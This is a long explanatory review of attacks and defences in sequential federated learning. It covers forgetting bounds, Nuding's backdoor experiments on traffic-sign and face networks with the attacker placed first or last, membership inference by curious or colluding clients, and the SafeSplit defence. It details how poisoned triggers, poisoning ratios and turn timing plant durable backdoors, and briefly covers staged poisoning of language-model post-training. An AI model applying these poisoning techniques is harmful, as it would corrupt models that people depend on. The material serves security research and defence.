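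Repetition rules this out. With three or more tasks in a cyclic order, they proved that forgetting falls towards zero at a guaranteed rate, although the better of their two rates depended on the number of weights. In *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting*, Jeong, Kong and colleagues removed this dependence by proving that forgetting after m cycles of N tasks is at most a constant times N²/m. They also explain that, in general, a model trained in a cyclic order settles into a loop with one stop per task, and that the loop shrinks to a single point if a joint solution exists. The two toy calculations show these two outcomes.

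Random orders work too, and Evron and colleagues' bound for them does not grow with the number of tasks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proved that, given enough tasks, forgetting vanishes under a random order even if every task appears only once. However, the guaranteed rate was slow. According to *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025), the best earlier bound that did not depend on the number of weights fell with the fourth root of the number of turns, while the theoretical limit falls with the number itself.

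Choosing the order deliberately can speed up learning, but it is risky. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) found that moving to a very different task each time brought models to a joint solution faster than a random order did. But for some collections of tasks, a single pass in such an order leaves a substantial error no matter how many tasks there are.

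These results assume that each client trains until its error is zero, which real clients rarely do. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) instead gave each task a fixed number of gradient steps, and found that the outcome again depends on whether one linear classifier can get every example right. If one can, forgetting vanishes as the cycles repeat; otherwise, the model approaches the best compromise only if the steps are smaller when the group plans to run more cycles. A small *a* is the same remedy in the calculation with conflicting targets.

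The theorems apply equally to every task, including an attacker's. If repeated cycles let a model retain what it learned from the first hospital, they also let it retain a backdoor from the first client.

### Li and Lyu's guarantee

The bounds that Li and Lyu proved limit the excess loss, meaning how far a model's average loss over the N clients is above that of the best model. The main assumptions are:

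- **Smooth losses.** A client's gradient cannot change abruptly when the weights change a little. The constant L limits how fast it can change.
- **Fair sampling.** The gradient from a random batch is right on average, and its variance is at most σ².
- **Limited disagreement.** At the best model, the clients' gradients cancel out overall, but individual clients still pull in different directions. ζ² is the average squared size of these pulls, and it has to be finite.
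- **Random order.** The clients draw a new random order for every cycle, and all of them take K steps with the same learning rate.

The simplest version of the result also requires strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least μ. After R cycles, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected excess loss is then at most

σ²/(μNKR) + Lσ²/(μ²NKR²) + Lζ²/(μ²NR²) + μD² · e^(−μR/L)

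where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The first two terms come from random batches, the third from disagreement between clients, and the last from the starting point. The bound for parallel averaging is the same except that N is missing from the second and third terms. With five clients, the term for disagreement is therefore five times smaller for sequential training. A sequential model changes hands N times per cycle, so it makes N rounds of progress while averaging makes one.

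A method with a better bound can still produce a worse model. Li and Lyu simulated two clients whose losses had the same curvature and whose targets were −1 and 1, the same setup as the conflicting-targets calculation with N = 2. Sequential training did worse than averaging, because averaging cancels the two pulls exactly while sequential training always ends near the target of whichever client trained last. When they gave the two losses different curvatures, sequential training did better. They suspect that the existing bounds underestimate averaging when clients differ only moderately.

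The pattern was similar with real images from CIFAR-10, divided among 500 clients, ten of which trained in each cycle. When each client had photographs from only one class, a ResNet-18 network trained for 20 steps per turn reached 77.0 per cent accuracy with sequential training and 44.6 per cent with averaging. With two classes per client, the gap was smaller, at 84.9 per cent for sequential training and 82.3 per cent for averaging. The best learning rate was lower for sequential training than for averaging, and lower still when the clients differed more, which is consistent with the shares in the one-weight calculation.

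In a follow-up, *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, Li and Lyu (2024) showed that the bounds for sequential training cannot be improved much when losses are convex and there are many cycles. Disagreement between honest clients can therefore leave an error that no learning rate removes within a given number of cycles.

None of these guarantees covers a malicious last turn. One reason is that the proof limits how far the model can move in a cycle by requiring ηNK to be at most 1/(6L). In the calculation with five targets, L is 1, so each client could close at most about 3 per cent of the gap to its target per turn. At that limit, with a fixed order, the last client's long-run share would be 0.214 and the first client's 0.187. The assumption therefore removes most of the advantage of going last, but an attacker doesn't have to follow it.

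The bound also holds on average over random orders. With a = 0.5 and a single pass, the attacker with target 10 moves w to 1.94 on average, close to the 2.0 that pooled training would give. But the attacker trains last one time in five, and the group then gets a model at 5.0. For convex losses, the bound applies to an average of the models from all the cycles, in which a single bad turn counts for less, and not to the model that the last client hands over.

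Finally, the result concerns the average loss on the clients' own data. If that average includes the attacker's loss, the best model is a compromise between the honest clients' objectives and the attacker's. If it includes only the honest clients' losses, a low average still does not rule out a backdoor. In the calculation with two weights, for example, the model can have zero error on the honest clients' data and a trigger response of 1.

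## Traffic signs: an attacker placed first or last in the cycle

In the two calculations, the effect of training order fades over repeated cycles if one model can satisfy every client, but persists if the clients' aims conflict. Nuding's TU Wien thesis contains measurements on real networks that help to determine which case applies. In these experiments, a malicious client trained either first or last in every cycle, with everything else unchanged.

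Nuding expected poisoned data to have more effect the later the model trained on it, and knew of no earlier work on backdoors in sequential learning. Nuding and Mayer (2022) returned to the subject in *Data Poisoning in Sequential and Parallel Federated Learning*, a paper for a computer security workshop.

### The set-up

The images come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of more than 50,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes. Nuding resized them to 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger was a green square covering about 1 per cent of the image, or roughly ten pixels. Its position varied but stayed near the centre so that it lay on the sign. Green is rare on traffic signs, which makes the square easy for a network to detect. Passers-by would probably ignore it, since real signs often have stickers.

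The network had about 11 million weights, with four convolutional layers that detect local patterns such as edges and three more layers that turn these patterns into an answer. Bengtson and colleagues had reached about 99 per cent accuracy with this design, using batches of 5 to 20 images. On Nuding's graphics card, one pass through the data took three hours with batches of 5. The experiments therefore used batches of 512, which shortened a pass to two and a half minutes but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

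All clients held the same amount of data, and the data were i.i.d. apart from the attacker's poisoning. One attacker joined 4, 9 or 19 honest clients for 100 cycles, and each client went through its own data once per turn, so with five clients a turn took at most 20 gradient steps. The attacker trained last (or first) in every cycle, so it could renew its backdoor 100 times.

The attacker in the timing experiments was also crude, because every image it trained on had the green square and the same false label. The basic attack allows a mix of poisoned and clean images.

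Nuding tested the model twice per cycle, once after the honest clients had all trained and once after the attacker had. The later test, at the end of the cycle, measures the model the group would release if it stopped there. Comparing it with the mid-cycle test shows how much the turns in between changed the model.

### One attacker among five clients

The table gives the number of cycles before accuracy reached 80 per cent, in the group with four honest clients.

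| Attacker's place | Measure | Tested after the honest turns | Tested after the attacker's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Clean accuracy | about 20 | about 75 |
| Last | Backdoor accuracy | more than 50 | at once |
| First | Clean accuracy | about 20 | more than 50 |
| First | Backdoor accuracy | about 45 | almost at once |

When the attacker trains last, the right-hand column applies to the released model. The backdoor works from the beginning, but the model needs about 75 cycles to classify 80 per cent of ordinary signs correctly. When the attacker trains first, the left-hand column applies, and accuracy on ordinary signs reaches 80 per cent after about 20 cycles, while the backdoor needs about 45.

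The two orders give similar results within each column. As in the one-weight calculation, moving the attacker mainly changes where in the cycle the group stops. The remaining differences, such as 45 cycles against more than 50, are too small to interpret because Nuding read these numbers off curves and reports no repeated runs.

In the first half of training, the model's accuracy swings widely within each cycle. At cycle 30, for example, the honest clients raise clean accuracy above 80 per cent, and the attacker's turn brings it back below that level. Backdoor accuracy falls while the honest clients train and rises when the attacker does. Nuding attributes these swings to catastrophic forgetting.

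The swings then shrank. After 100 cycles, clean accuracy and backdoor accuracy were both above 95 per cent, whether the attacker trained first or last. Nuding concluded that the order is very important if training is short but does not matter if it is long enough, and suggested putting trusted clients last as a possible defence. Mayer, who assisted with the thesis, wrote in a summary of the same experiments that the attacker's timing "has a big impact on the performance", but did not mention the length of training.

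The swings shrink, as expected if the clients' aims are compatible, and the calculation with two weights reproduces the whole pattern. With conflicting targets, the swings would have continued throughout training. Compatible aims make sense for a network of this size, which has enough weights to learn both that a plain stop sign is a stop sign and that a green square requires a different answer.

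### When the backdoor becomes usable

The immediate success of the attacker that trains last does not by itself show that the network has learned to respond to the square. The attacker's images all have the same label, so the quickest way to lower the loss on them is to make the network give that label to every image, with or without the square. Such a network would have a backdoor accuracy of 100 per cent but would be useless for reading signs.

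Something close to this probably happened in the early cycles. Clean accuracy was low after the attacker's turns, and in one run with smaller batches it fell to zero. High backdoor accuracy at that stage shows that one turn is enough to take over the network's answers, but not that the network has learned to react to the square.

If a backdoor is usable only when the same model reaches 80 per cent on both measures, the attacker did better by training first. It needed about 45 cycles to get a usable backdoor, compared with about 75 when it trained last.

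The attacker's data explains this result. A client that trains last gets what it trains for, and this one trained only for the false label. When it went first, the four honest clients after it repaired the model's accuracy on clean images. An attacker that mixes ordinary images into its data can do this repair during its own turn, so it would have much less reason to want honest clients after it. The timing experiments did not include such an attacker, so they probably understate how much a competent attacker gains by training last.

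The damage to clean accuracy also makes this attacker easy to notice. Between about cycle 20 and cycle 75, it received a model that classified more than 80 per cent of ordinary signs correctly and passed on one that classified fewer correctly. The client that starts the next cycle could detect this drop by testing the model on its own images, without knowing anything about the trigger. For comparison, it would need test results or a checkpoint from before the attacker's turn.

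By cycle 100 the drop had almost disappeared, so a group that looked only at the finished model would have seen nothing wrong. The i.i.d. data also made the drop easier to spot. Among hospitals with different kinds of scans, a drop caused by a malicious client could be mistaken for the swings that honest clients cause when they train.

### More clients and smaller batches

Adding honest clients hardly weakened the attack. When the attacker trained first, the backdoor took hold 2 cycles later with 9 honest clients than with 4, and 10 cycles later with 19 than with 4. When the attacker trained last, Nuding found almost no difference between the three groups. One malicious client in 20 raised backdoor accuracy above 95 per cent by the end of training.

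This appears to differ greatly from the result of the one-weight calculation. If every honest turn halved the attacker's contribution, a sixteenth of it would remain after four turns and about two millionths after 19.

The way the images were divided may explain part of the gap, though. If the same collection is split among more clients, each client, including the attacker, has fewer images and a shorter turn. The honest clients' share of all the training then rises only from 80 per cent with 5 clients to 95 per cent with 20. The small effect of client numbers is therefore weaker evidence for compatible aims than the shrinking swings are.

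Batch size made a larger difference. Nuding repeated the run with four honest clients and the attacker first, but used batches of 128 instead of 512. Clean accuracy swung between 0 and 95 per cent during the first 50 cycles.

With the smaller batches, a client takes four times as many steps per turn on the same images, all of them towards fitting its own data. In the one-weight calculation, a turn that closed 50 per cent of the gap to a client's target would close 94 per cent of it with four times as many steps.

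The main result may depend on the batch size. Batches of 512 were used because the hardware was slow, and they kept the swings small. With the batches of 5 to 20 that Bengtson and colleagues used, each turn would have had roughly 25 to 100 times as many steps. The order might still stop mattering eventually, but 100 cycles may not be enough.

### The effect of order without an attacker

Even in an honest group, one client can have data that the others lack, and a backdoor is an extreme case of this. Nuding studied the honest case with five clients. All five had images of 34 sign classes, which made up about 80 per cent of the data, and only one had images of the other nine. In a second version, one client alone had images of about half of the classes. The client with the exclusive classes trained either first or last in each cycle.

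The table shows percentage accuracy after 100 cycles, averaged over all classes. For comparison, accuracy with i.i.d. data was 94.75 per cent for sequential training and 94.26 per cent for parallel averaging.

| Classes that only one client has | That client first | That client last | Parallel averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 43 | 93.49 | 91.82 | 86.27 |
| About half | 91.80 | 91.66 | 49.87 |

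When the client with the exclusive classes trained last, the network learned those classes sooner than the ones all clients had. When that client trained first, the network learned them more slowly and never classified some of them as accurately as with i.i.d. data. Nuding describes the last position as an indirect boost for what the client there teaches the network.

Despite the boost, average accuracy with nine exclusive classes was 1.67 points lower when the client holding them trained last, because the network learned some of the common classes more slowly or less well. Huang and colleagues also found a drop, of 2.3 points, when they moved a noisy centre to the end of the cycle. In the traffic-sign experiment with half of the classes exclusive, however, the difference was only 0.14 points, which is too small to establish from single runs.

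Sequential training performed much better than parallel averaging on the uneven data, especially in the second version. The retention that helps an honest client with rare signs also helps an attacker, because a model that still recognises signs held by only one client in five can also retain a trigger used by only one in five.

### The same attack under parallel averaging

Nuding also ran the attack with a server that averages the clients' models. With four honest clients and one attacker whose data were all poisoned, backdoor accuracy stayed near zero for the first 60 passes through the data. It reached about 80 per cent after 100 passes and 95 per cent after 145. With one attacker among ten clients, it stayed below 1 per cent.

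The share of attackers alone did not explain this. Two attackers in a group of ten were far less successful than one in a group of five, although attackers made up a fifth of the clients in both cases. In a chain, by contrast, one attacker among 20 clients succeeded whether it trained first or last in the cycle.

In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) describe how other users' updates quickly drown out an attacker's under parallel averaging. They improved such attacks by accounting for what the other users would do next. An attacker at the start of a chain faces a similar difficulty because others train after it, and Nuding's attacker did not plan for them.

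However, the comparison between the two kinds of training is not entirely fair. In these experiments the server averaged the models after every batch, so five clients together made roughly one step where a chain would have made five.

The 145 passes under averaging therefore contained about as many steps as 29 cycles of sequential training. With ten clients, each pass contains half as many steps. Even without an attacker, averaging among ten clients needed more than 100 passes to reach the accuracy of smaller groups. Some of its apparent resistance to the backdoor may be due to slow learning.

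Model replacement, the stronger attack with scaled-up weights, still removes most of the protection. With four honest clients and one attacker, it brought both clean accuracy and backdoor accuracy above 95 per cent after 100 passes when 25 or 50 per cent of the attacker's images were poisoned. When all of them were poisoned, clean accuracy collapsed, because the attacker's model largely replaces the shared model and therefore also has to classify ordinary signs correctly.

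The attack also depended on the trigger's size and colour. With a green square half the original size, it failed when 25 or 50 per cent of the images were poisoned. It worked at 75 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 43 per cent. Black is a common colour on signs, and a black square of the original size succeeded only when half of the images were poisoned.

The last client in a chain does not need to scale anything, but the results on mixing still apply in principle. They suggest that an attacker that trains last could avoid most of the damage to clean accuracy by poisoning between a quarter and half of its images.

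### Faces

The second set of experiments used the Yale Face Database, which has 11 greyscale photographs of each of 15 people. Nuding used nine photographs of each person for training and two for testing, and added mirrored, brighter and darker copies. The trigger was a full beard in one series and black glasses in another. An app fitted them to each face, so the triggers were similar but never identical. The attacker wanted the network to identify anyone wearing the trigger as person 1, which could let a stranger into a building that uses face recognition.

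The table shows backdoor accuracy in per cent at the end of 100 cycles. Where there is a range, it covers the two triggers.

| Clients, including one attacker | Attacker last | Attacker first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 to 87 | about 67 |
| 10 | 71 to 72 | 57 |

The order still made a difference of 14 to 20 points after 100 cycles, unlike with traffic signs. When the number of clients doubled, the attacker lost at least ten points, whether it trained first or last. In the smaller group, accuracy still rose and fell within each cycle at the end of training. With glasses as the trigger and the attacker first, clean accuracy swung by about 15 points and backdoor accuracy by about 20.

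Several factors could explain the difference. The network had only 135 original training photographs, and the triggers varied from face to face. Both could make the backdoor harder to learn and easier to lose. Nuding also used a different network and training method from those in the traffic-sign study. The experiments do not separate these causes, but they do show that no fixed number of cycles is enough for the order to stop mattering in every task, so a group cannot rely on 100 cycles because that was enough for another task.

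The numbers are rough because only about 20 of the original test photographs had a trigger added. A difference of 14 points corresponds to about three photographs and their altered copies. Some figures for the beard and the glasses also appear to be swapped between different parts of the thesis, so it is hard to tell which trigger worked better. The effect of training order is more reliable because it is in the same direction for both triggers and both group sizes.

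Natural features can also interfere with a realistic trigger. In one test, the network mistook four images of a person with an added beard for another person in the collection, who had a real full beard, rather than for person number 1.

The basic attack was again ineffective under parallel averaging, with backdoor accuracy below 30 per cent even when three of the ten clients were attackers. Model replacement, in which the attacker scales its weights, reached 81 to 83 per cent in a group of five with half of the images poisoned, but it reduced clean accuracy from 85 per cent without an attack to 72 per cent with the beard and 52 per cent with the glasses. The basic attack, which uses ordinary training, did at least as well from the last place in a chain of five. It reached 81 to 87 per cent and left clean accuracy between 77 and 92 per cent.

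### A client that joins only in the final cycle

In all these experiments, the attacker took part in every cycle. None of them tested a client that trains only once, at the very end, although training last should matter most in that case.

The measurements from Nuding's long runs cannot fill this gap. In the first cycles, the attacker trained a network that had learned almost nothing, so it could easily reach a high backdoor accuracy. By the last cycles, it had already trained the network dozens of times, so its turn no longer did much damage to clean accuracy. An attacker that first joined in the final cycle would receive a well-trained network that had never been trained on the trigger. Mixing in ordinary images might keep clean accuracy intact, as in the two-weight calculation, but how many steps this attacker would need is unknown.

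A design from research on parallel averaging could be used to measure directly how much protection each later honest client provides. In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), the attack begins at a chosen round and continues for a fixed number of rounds, after which the malicious clients behave honestly. This lets the researchers measure separately whether a backdoor works during the attack and how long it survives afterwards. In a chain, the same design could start with an honestly trained model, add one malicious turn, and then test the model after one, two or more honest turns.

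Nuding also tested only one attacker at a time in the timing experiments. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* looks at several attackers in a different kind of sequence. Developers usually train large language models in stages, for example first on sample answers and then on people's preferences between answers, and the data for each stage may come from a different source. The study found that attackers who each poison a different stage can together exploit weaknesses that don't show up when the stages are examined separately. The result does not transfer directly to hospitals or owners of traffic-sign images taking turns to train a model, because they all use the same training method, while the stages use different ones. It is still a reason to test chains with two cooperating attackers, one early and one late, where the second only has to strengthen a backdoor that the first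 has planted.

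## What a client can learn about the data of those before it

A client that trains late receives a model already trained on other clients' data. It can tamper with the model, as the attacker in the traffic-sign experiments did, or it can train honestly and search the model for traces of that data. Security researchers call the second kind of client honest-but-curious, because it follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should.

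One way a client can learn about earlier clients' data is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, say a patient's scan, and wants to know whether a hospital trained on it. If the hospital used only scans of people with brain tumours, finding that it used this scan reveals the patient's diagnosis.

### Why overfitting gives records away

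A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training records that do not apply to new ones. It is then more accurate and more confident on training records than on new ones. For example, it might give the correct class a probability of 0.99 for a training record and only 0.6 for a similar new one.

Even a crude rule can exploit this difference: guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If half of the tested records are from the training data, the rule is right with probability

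½ + ½ · (training accuracy − test accuracy)

Pustozerova and Mayer measured both accuracies on 10,000 shopping records. Each record has 600 yes-or-no entries showing which products a person bought. They grouped shoppers with similar habits into 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes, and the network had to predict a shopper's class. The table shows percentages for networks trained on all the records in one place. The crude rule's results follow from the formula, and the last column gives the accuracy of their own, more refined attack.

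| Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Crude rule | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.8 | 78.1 | 58.9 | 61.4 |
| 20 | 97.4 | 72.6 | 62.4 | 65.3 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 72.8 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 56.7 | 71.2 | 77.1 |

Guessing at random would score 50. Most of the attack's success above that level comes from overfitting that even the crude rule can detect.

### A curious client in the chain

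For the sequential version, Pustozerova and Mayer divided the 10,000 records at random among 3, 10 or 15 clients, which gave each client 3,333, 1,000 or 666 records. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons passed through all the clients five times. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker trains ten "shadow models" with the same design as the shared model, on similar records that no client used.
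2. It runs each shadow model on records from that model's training data and on other records. It knows which are which, so it can label the outputs "in" or "out".
3. It trains a second network, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of output apart.
4. It runs the record it is interested in through the shared model and gives the output to the attack model.

The researchers repeated the attack after every client's turn, always against the same victim. Half of the test records came from the victim's training data, and no client had trained on the other half.

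From the second cycle on, the attack usually worked best right after the victim's turn and grew weaker as the next clients trained. With three clients, this peak was clear when each turn lasted 200 epochs, but weak or absent when each lasted 100. The next table compares some of the highest accuracies, in per cent, with those of two attacks that do not depend on position in the chain. One uses only the final model to infer whether any client had the record. The other targets a model trained on pooled data.

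| Clients | Classes | Right after the victim's turn | Final model, any client | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | about 80 | 71 | 73 |
| 10 | 100 | 88 | 72 | 77 |
| 15 | 10 | 69 | 62 | 61 |
| 15 | 50 | 87 | 71 | 73 |
| 15 | 100 | 92 | 69 to 70 | 77 |

An outsider with only the final model therefore learned about as much as it would have from a model trained on pooled data, or less, and could not tell which client had held the record. An insider that received the model directly from the victim learned much more. However, the most successful attack was on a model whose test accuracy was about 10 per cent lower than after pooled training.

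The equal mix of test records also makes the attack look more useful than it might be in practice. With 15 clients and 50 classes, its accuracy was 87 per cent and its precision (the share of "in" answers that were correct) was 80 per cent. These figures imply that it flagged nearly all of the victim's records and about a quarter of the others. At those rates, if only one candidate in a hundred had been in the training data, about 96 per cent of the flagged records would have been false alarms.

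### Small datasets and long turns

Dataset size also weakens the comparison with pooled training. The pooled model learned from 10,000 records, while a client in a chain of 15 had only 666, and networks overfit more easily on small datasets. The master's thesis *Selection Principles for Federated Machine Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Settings* (Pustozerova, 2020) repeated the experiments with 30,000 records, so that each client in a chain of three had 10,000, as many as the central model used for comparison.

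With equal amounts of data, the chain leaked less than the central model for 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes. For 100 classes, the highest attack accuracy was 72.4 per cent against the chain and 75.1 per cent against the central model. A client with plenty of data may therefore expose its records less by joining a chain than by publishing a model trained on those records alone. Clients with few records are in greater danger, and they also have the most reason to join.

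With 15 clients and 100 classes, cutting each client's turn from 200 epochs to 50 lowered the highest attack accuracy from 80.8 to 73.6 per cent and raised the model's test accuracy from 63.2 to 68.6 per cent.

In some tasks, the attack's success stopped peaking after the victim's turn as training continued. Pustozerova also used 1,200 location records, divided among two to six clients. In most of these runs, the attack worked about equally well after any client's turn from the third cycle on. The clients had so little data that the model had probably learned all it could by then.

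### Two colluders around a victim

A client acting alone receives one model per cycle, the one its predecessor has just trained. It also knows the model it passed on in the previous cycle, but all the other clients have trained since then, so the difference between the two models combines all their updates. Two colluding clients on either side of a victim can isolate the victim's update. In the order A, B, C, D, E, client B knows the exact weights it sent to C, and D knows the exact weights it received from C. If B and D compare these weights, the difference comes entirely from C's training.

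Pustozerova and Mayer warn that two or more malicious clients can work out which client held a record by pooling the models they have seen and tracking how the attack's success changes across them. They inferred this from the peaks in the attack's success after the victim's turn. They ran the attack on one version of the shared model at a time, so their experiments did not measure how much comparing versions directly would help.

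*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) explains why seeing successive versions of a model should reveal much more than seeing only the last one. It starts with a running average instead of a network. Suppose batches of ten numbers arrive one after another, and the average is 5.0 after four batches and 5.2 after five. The fifth batch must then have had an average of 5 × 5.2 − 4 × 5.0 = 6.0. An observer who sees both averages only has to decide whether a certain number was among the ten in that batch, while an observer who sees only the average after 100 batches has to decide whether it was among 1,000.

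The researchers proved that, in this simple case, the averages just before and just after a record enters contain all the usable evidence about it. That evidence stays equally strong however many batches follow, while the evidence in the final average keeps getting weaker. The same idea works for gradient training. If the victim used a record, the weights should shift slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that record. In tests with a simple classifier for pictures of clothing, trained in up to ten phases, comparing the models from before and after the victim's training revealed more than examining the final model.

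Those tests used each record in only one phase. In a cyclic chain, the victim trains on the same records in every cycle, so later models also contain traces of them. For the running average, Michel and colleagues showed that evidence from several known entry times accumulates. Colluders who surround the same victim in every cycle would probably benefit similarly.

Colluders may be able to learn more than membership from the two models. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) considers an attacker that tries to reconstruct a client's data from the number of records the client holds and the model's weights before and after local training. The server has this information in parallel averaging. Colluders in a chain have both sets of weights but may have to guess the number of records.

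### Whether being late helps

A client that wants to learn about another client's data benefits most from training directly after that client, wherever in the order that is. If the cycles repeat in a fixed order, even the first client trains after another, since it receives the last client's model from the second cycle on. Training last helps an attacker that plants a backdoor, because no one trains after it.

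In a single pass, the first client learns nothing about the others during training, while the last receives a model that all the others have trained. However, each turn makes the data of earlier clients harder to infer from the model, so the last client can learn the most about the client just before it.

Training last is a privacy risk for an honest client. The group releases the model as it stands after that client's turn, which is when membership inference against its records tends to work best. In the chain of three, Pustozerova found the same peak in attack success for the last client's data as for the others'. Anyone who obtains the released model can therefore run the attack at that point, when normally only the next client could.

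With parallel averaging, only the server receives each client's model, and the other clients see only the average. The individual models are not necessarily safer than those in a chain. With 15 clients, 100 classes and 200 epochs per turn, Pustozerova's attack reached 88.8 per cent on a client's model before averaging, compared with 80.8 per cent in the chain. With 50 epochs, it reached 58.8 per cent before averaging and 73.6 per cent in the chain. But a client would have to intercept another client's model under averaging, whereas in a chain the previous client sends it one.

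Passive membership inference, unlike poisoning, leaves the model unchanged, so testing the model cannot reveal it. An attacker can also combine the two. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, describes clients that manipulate their contributions to learn about other clients' data. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a way to detect such active attackers, but notes that one of its warning signals misses passive ones.

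### Hiding the data and the path

Pustozerova tried to reduce the leak by adding noise to the clients' data. In a chain of 15 clients, each one reversed all the yes-or-no entries in half of its records. With 50 classes, this lowered the attack's accuracy by almost 10 per cent and the model's by 3 per cent. With 100 classes, the model's accuracy fell by about 10 per cent, which is a large loss for the protection gained.

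Pustozerova and Mayer also suggest drawing a new order for every cycle, so that insiders no longer know when a particular client trained. They did not test this, and it only works if the order stays secret. Two colluders who know the order can wait for a cycle in which one of them trains immediately before a given client and the other immediately after. With five clients in random order, this has a one in ten chance of happening in any given cycle and an 88 per cent chance of happening at least once in 20 cycles.

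Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's or one client's data can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. Clients achieve this by adding random noise. In *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization*, Cyffers and Bellet (2020) asked how much noise is needed when clients are honest-but-curious and see only the messages they send or receive.

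When clients in a ring add private numbers to a running total, a single client sees the total once per cycle, when everyone else's numbers are mixed together, so a little noise per cycle is enough. Two colluding clients on either side of a victim can defeat this by comparing totals. If the total is 300 before the victim's turn and 340 after it, they learn that the victim added 40, unless the victim was the client that added the noise. Spreading the noise over all the clients helps, but a client between two colluders still has much weaker protection. In gradient training, the victim's protection grows with the number of steps between its turn and the observer's, so it has no extra protection against the client immediately after it.

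Cyffers and Bellet therefore send the model to a randomly chosen client after every step and hide who sent it and who receives it next. A few colluding clients then learn little more than a single client would if it received the model more often. In a simulation with 2,000 clients, a simple classifier trained this way was nearly as accurate as one trained by a trusted central party with the same privacy guarantee. Small groups benefit less. In an example with sums, the proven privacy bound was better than that of ordinary local noise only with about 20 or more clients, far more than in a chain of five hospitals.

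*Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks* (2024) gives a separate privacy guarantee for each pair of clients when the model moves at random between neighbours in a network. *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) calculates the leakage between pairs more tightly, so clients need less noise for the same guarantee. *Source Anonymity for Private Random Walk Decentralized Learning* (2025) uses encryption to hide which client a model came from, without requiring noise, but a recipient that can read the model could still test whether someone trained on a particular record.

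## Split learning: going back to the last checkpoint judged clean

Noise and anonymous routing protect the clients' records but do not stop backdoors. To stop a backdoor, someone has to check each turn before the next client trains the model further, and in a plain chain of hospitals nobody can do this. Split learning adds a server that runs most of the network during every client's turn. The server can keep copies of the model and go back to an older one when a turn looks suspicious. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to defend against malicious clients.

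### A network divided between clients and server

Split learning suits clients whose devices are too weak to train a whole network. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) describes several versions. In the simplest, the client runs the first layers and the server runs the rest, so the server needs the labels to compute the loss. U-shaped split learning keeps the labels private by cutting the network into three parts. The client runs the first layers, called the head, and the last layers, called the tail. The server runs the layers in between, called the backbone.

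Training on one batch works as follows:

1. The client runs its images through the head and sends the output to the server.
2. The server runs this output through the backbone and sends the result back.
3. The client runs the result through the tail, compares the answers with its labels and computes the loss.
4. The gradients travel the same way in reverse. The client updates the tail, the server updates the backbone, and the client updates the head.

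At the end of its turn, the client passes the head and tail to the next client, while the backbone stays on the server. So the next client starts from exactly the model the previous client left, as in any other form of sequential learning. In the ResNet-18 network that Rieger and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the backbone holds 99.9 per cent of the 11.2 million weights.

The server never sees the images, the labels, the head or the tail. A malicious client computes the loss itself, so it can send back gradients that serve any aim, and these gradients change the backbone. The server can examine only how the backbone changed.

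### Why defences for parallel averaging do not carry over

In parallel averaging, all clients start from the same weights, so the server can compare their updates directly and treat one that differs greatly from the rest as suspicious. In a chain, every client starts from a different model, so even two clients with identical data produce different updates. In the one-weight calculation, if two clients both have a target of 10 and each close half of the remaining gap, the first moves the model by 5 and the second by only 2.5.

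Detecting an attack late also wastes more work in a chain. A server that averages can wait for all the results and leave out the bad ones. If the third of ten clients in a chain is malicious and the server detects this only at the end of the cycle, it has to discard the seven later turns as well, because those clients trained on a poisoned model. Repeating the cycle without the suspect doesn't guarantee a clean model either, because another attacker may have behaved honestly the first time in order to attack during the repeat. And if the server repeated the cycle whenever one client stood out, training might never end, even if every client were honest.

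Rieger and colleagues adapted three defences from parallel averaging to split learning. Krum selects updates close to many others, FreqFed groups updates by their frequency content, and differential privacy limits the size of updates and adds noise. None stopped the backdoor on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data.

### How SafeSplit chooses a checkpoint

SafeSplit runs after every turn. With N clients, it works like this:

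1. The server stores the backbones from the last N turns.
2. It gives each one a frequency score and a rotational score. A high score means that the client's update was unlike most of the others.
3. A backbone passes if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores.
4. The next client starts from the newest backbone that passes, together with the head and tail that belong to it.

For the last step, each client signs its head and tail and forwards them along with those of earlier clients. The signatures let the next client verify where the earlier heads and tails came from.

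The frequency score uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For M numbers S(0) to S(M − 1), and leaving out constants, the strength of wave number k is

X(k) = Σₘ S(m) · cos(kπ(2m + 1) / 2M)

If four neighbouring weights change by 1, 1, 1 and 1, only the lowest frequency is present. If they change by 1, −1, 1 and −1, the highest dominates. SafeSplit applies a two-dimensional version to each client's update and keeps only the low frequencies:

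Sₜ = DCT_low(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁)

Here Bₜ is the backbone after turn t and Bₜ₋₁ is the one before it. The server measures the distance ‖Sᵢ − Sⱼ‖ between every pair of updates. A backbone's frequency score is the sum of its N/2 + 1 smallest distances. Leaving out the largest distances prevents attackers from making honest models look bad by submitting extreme ones.

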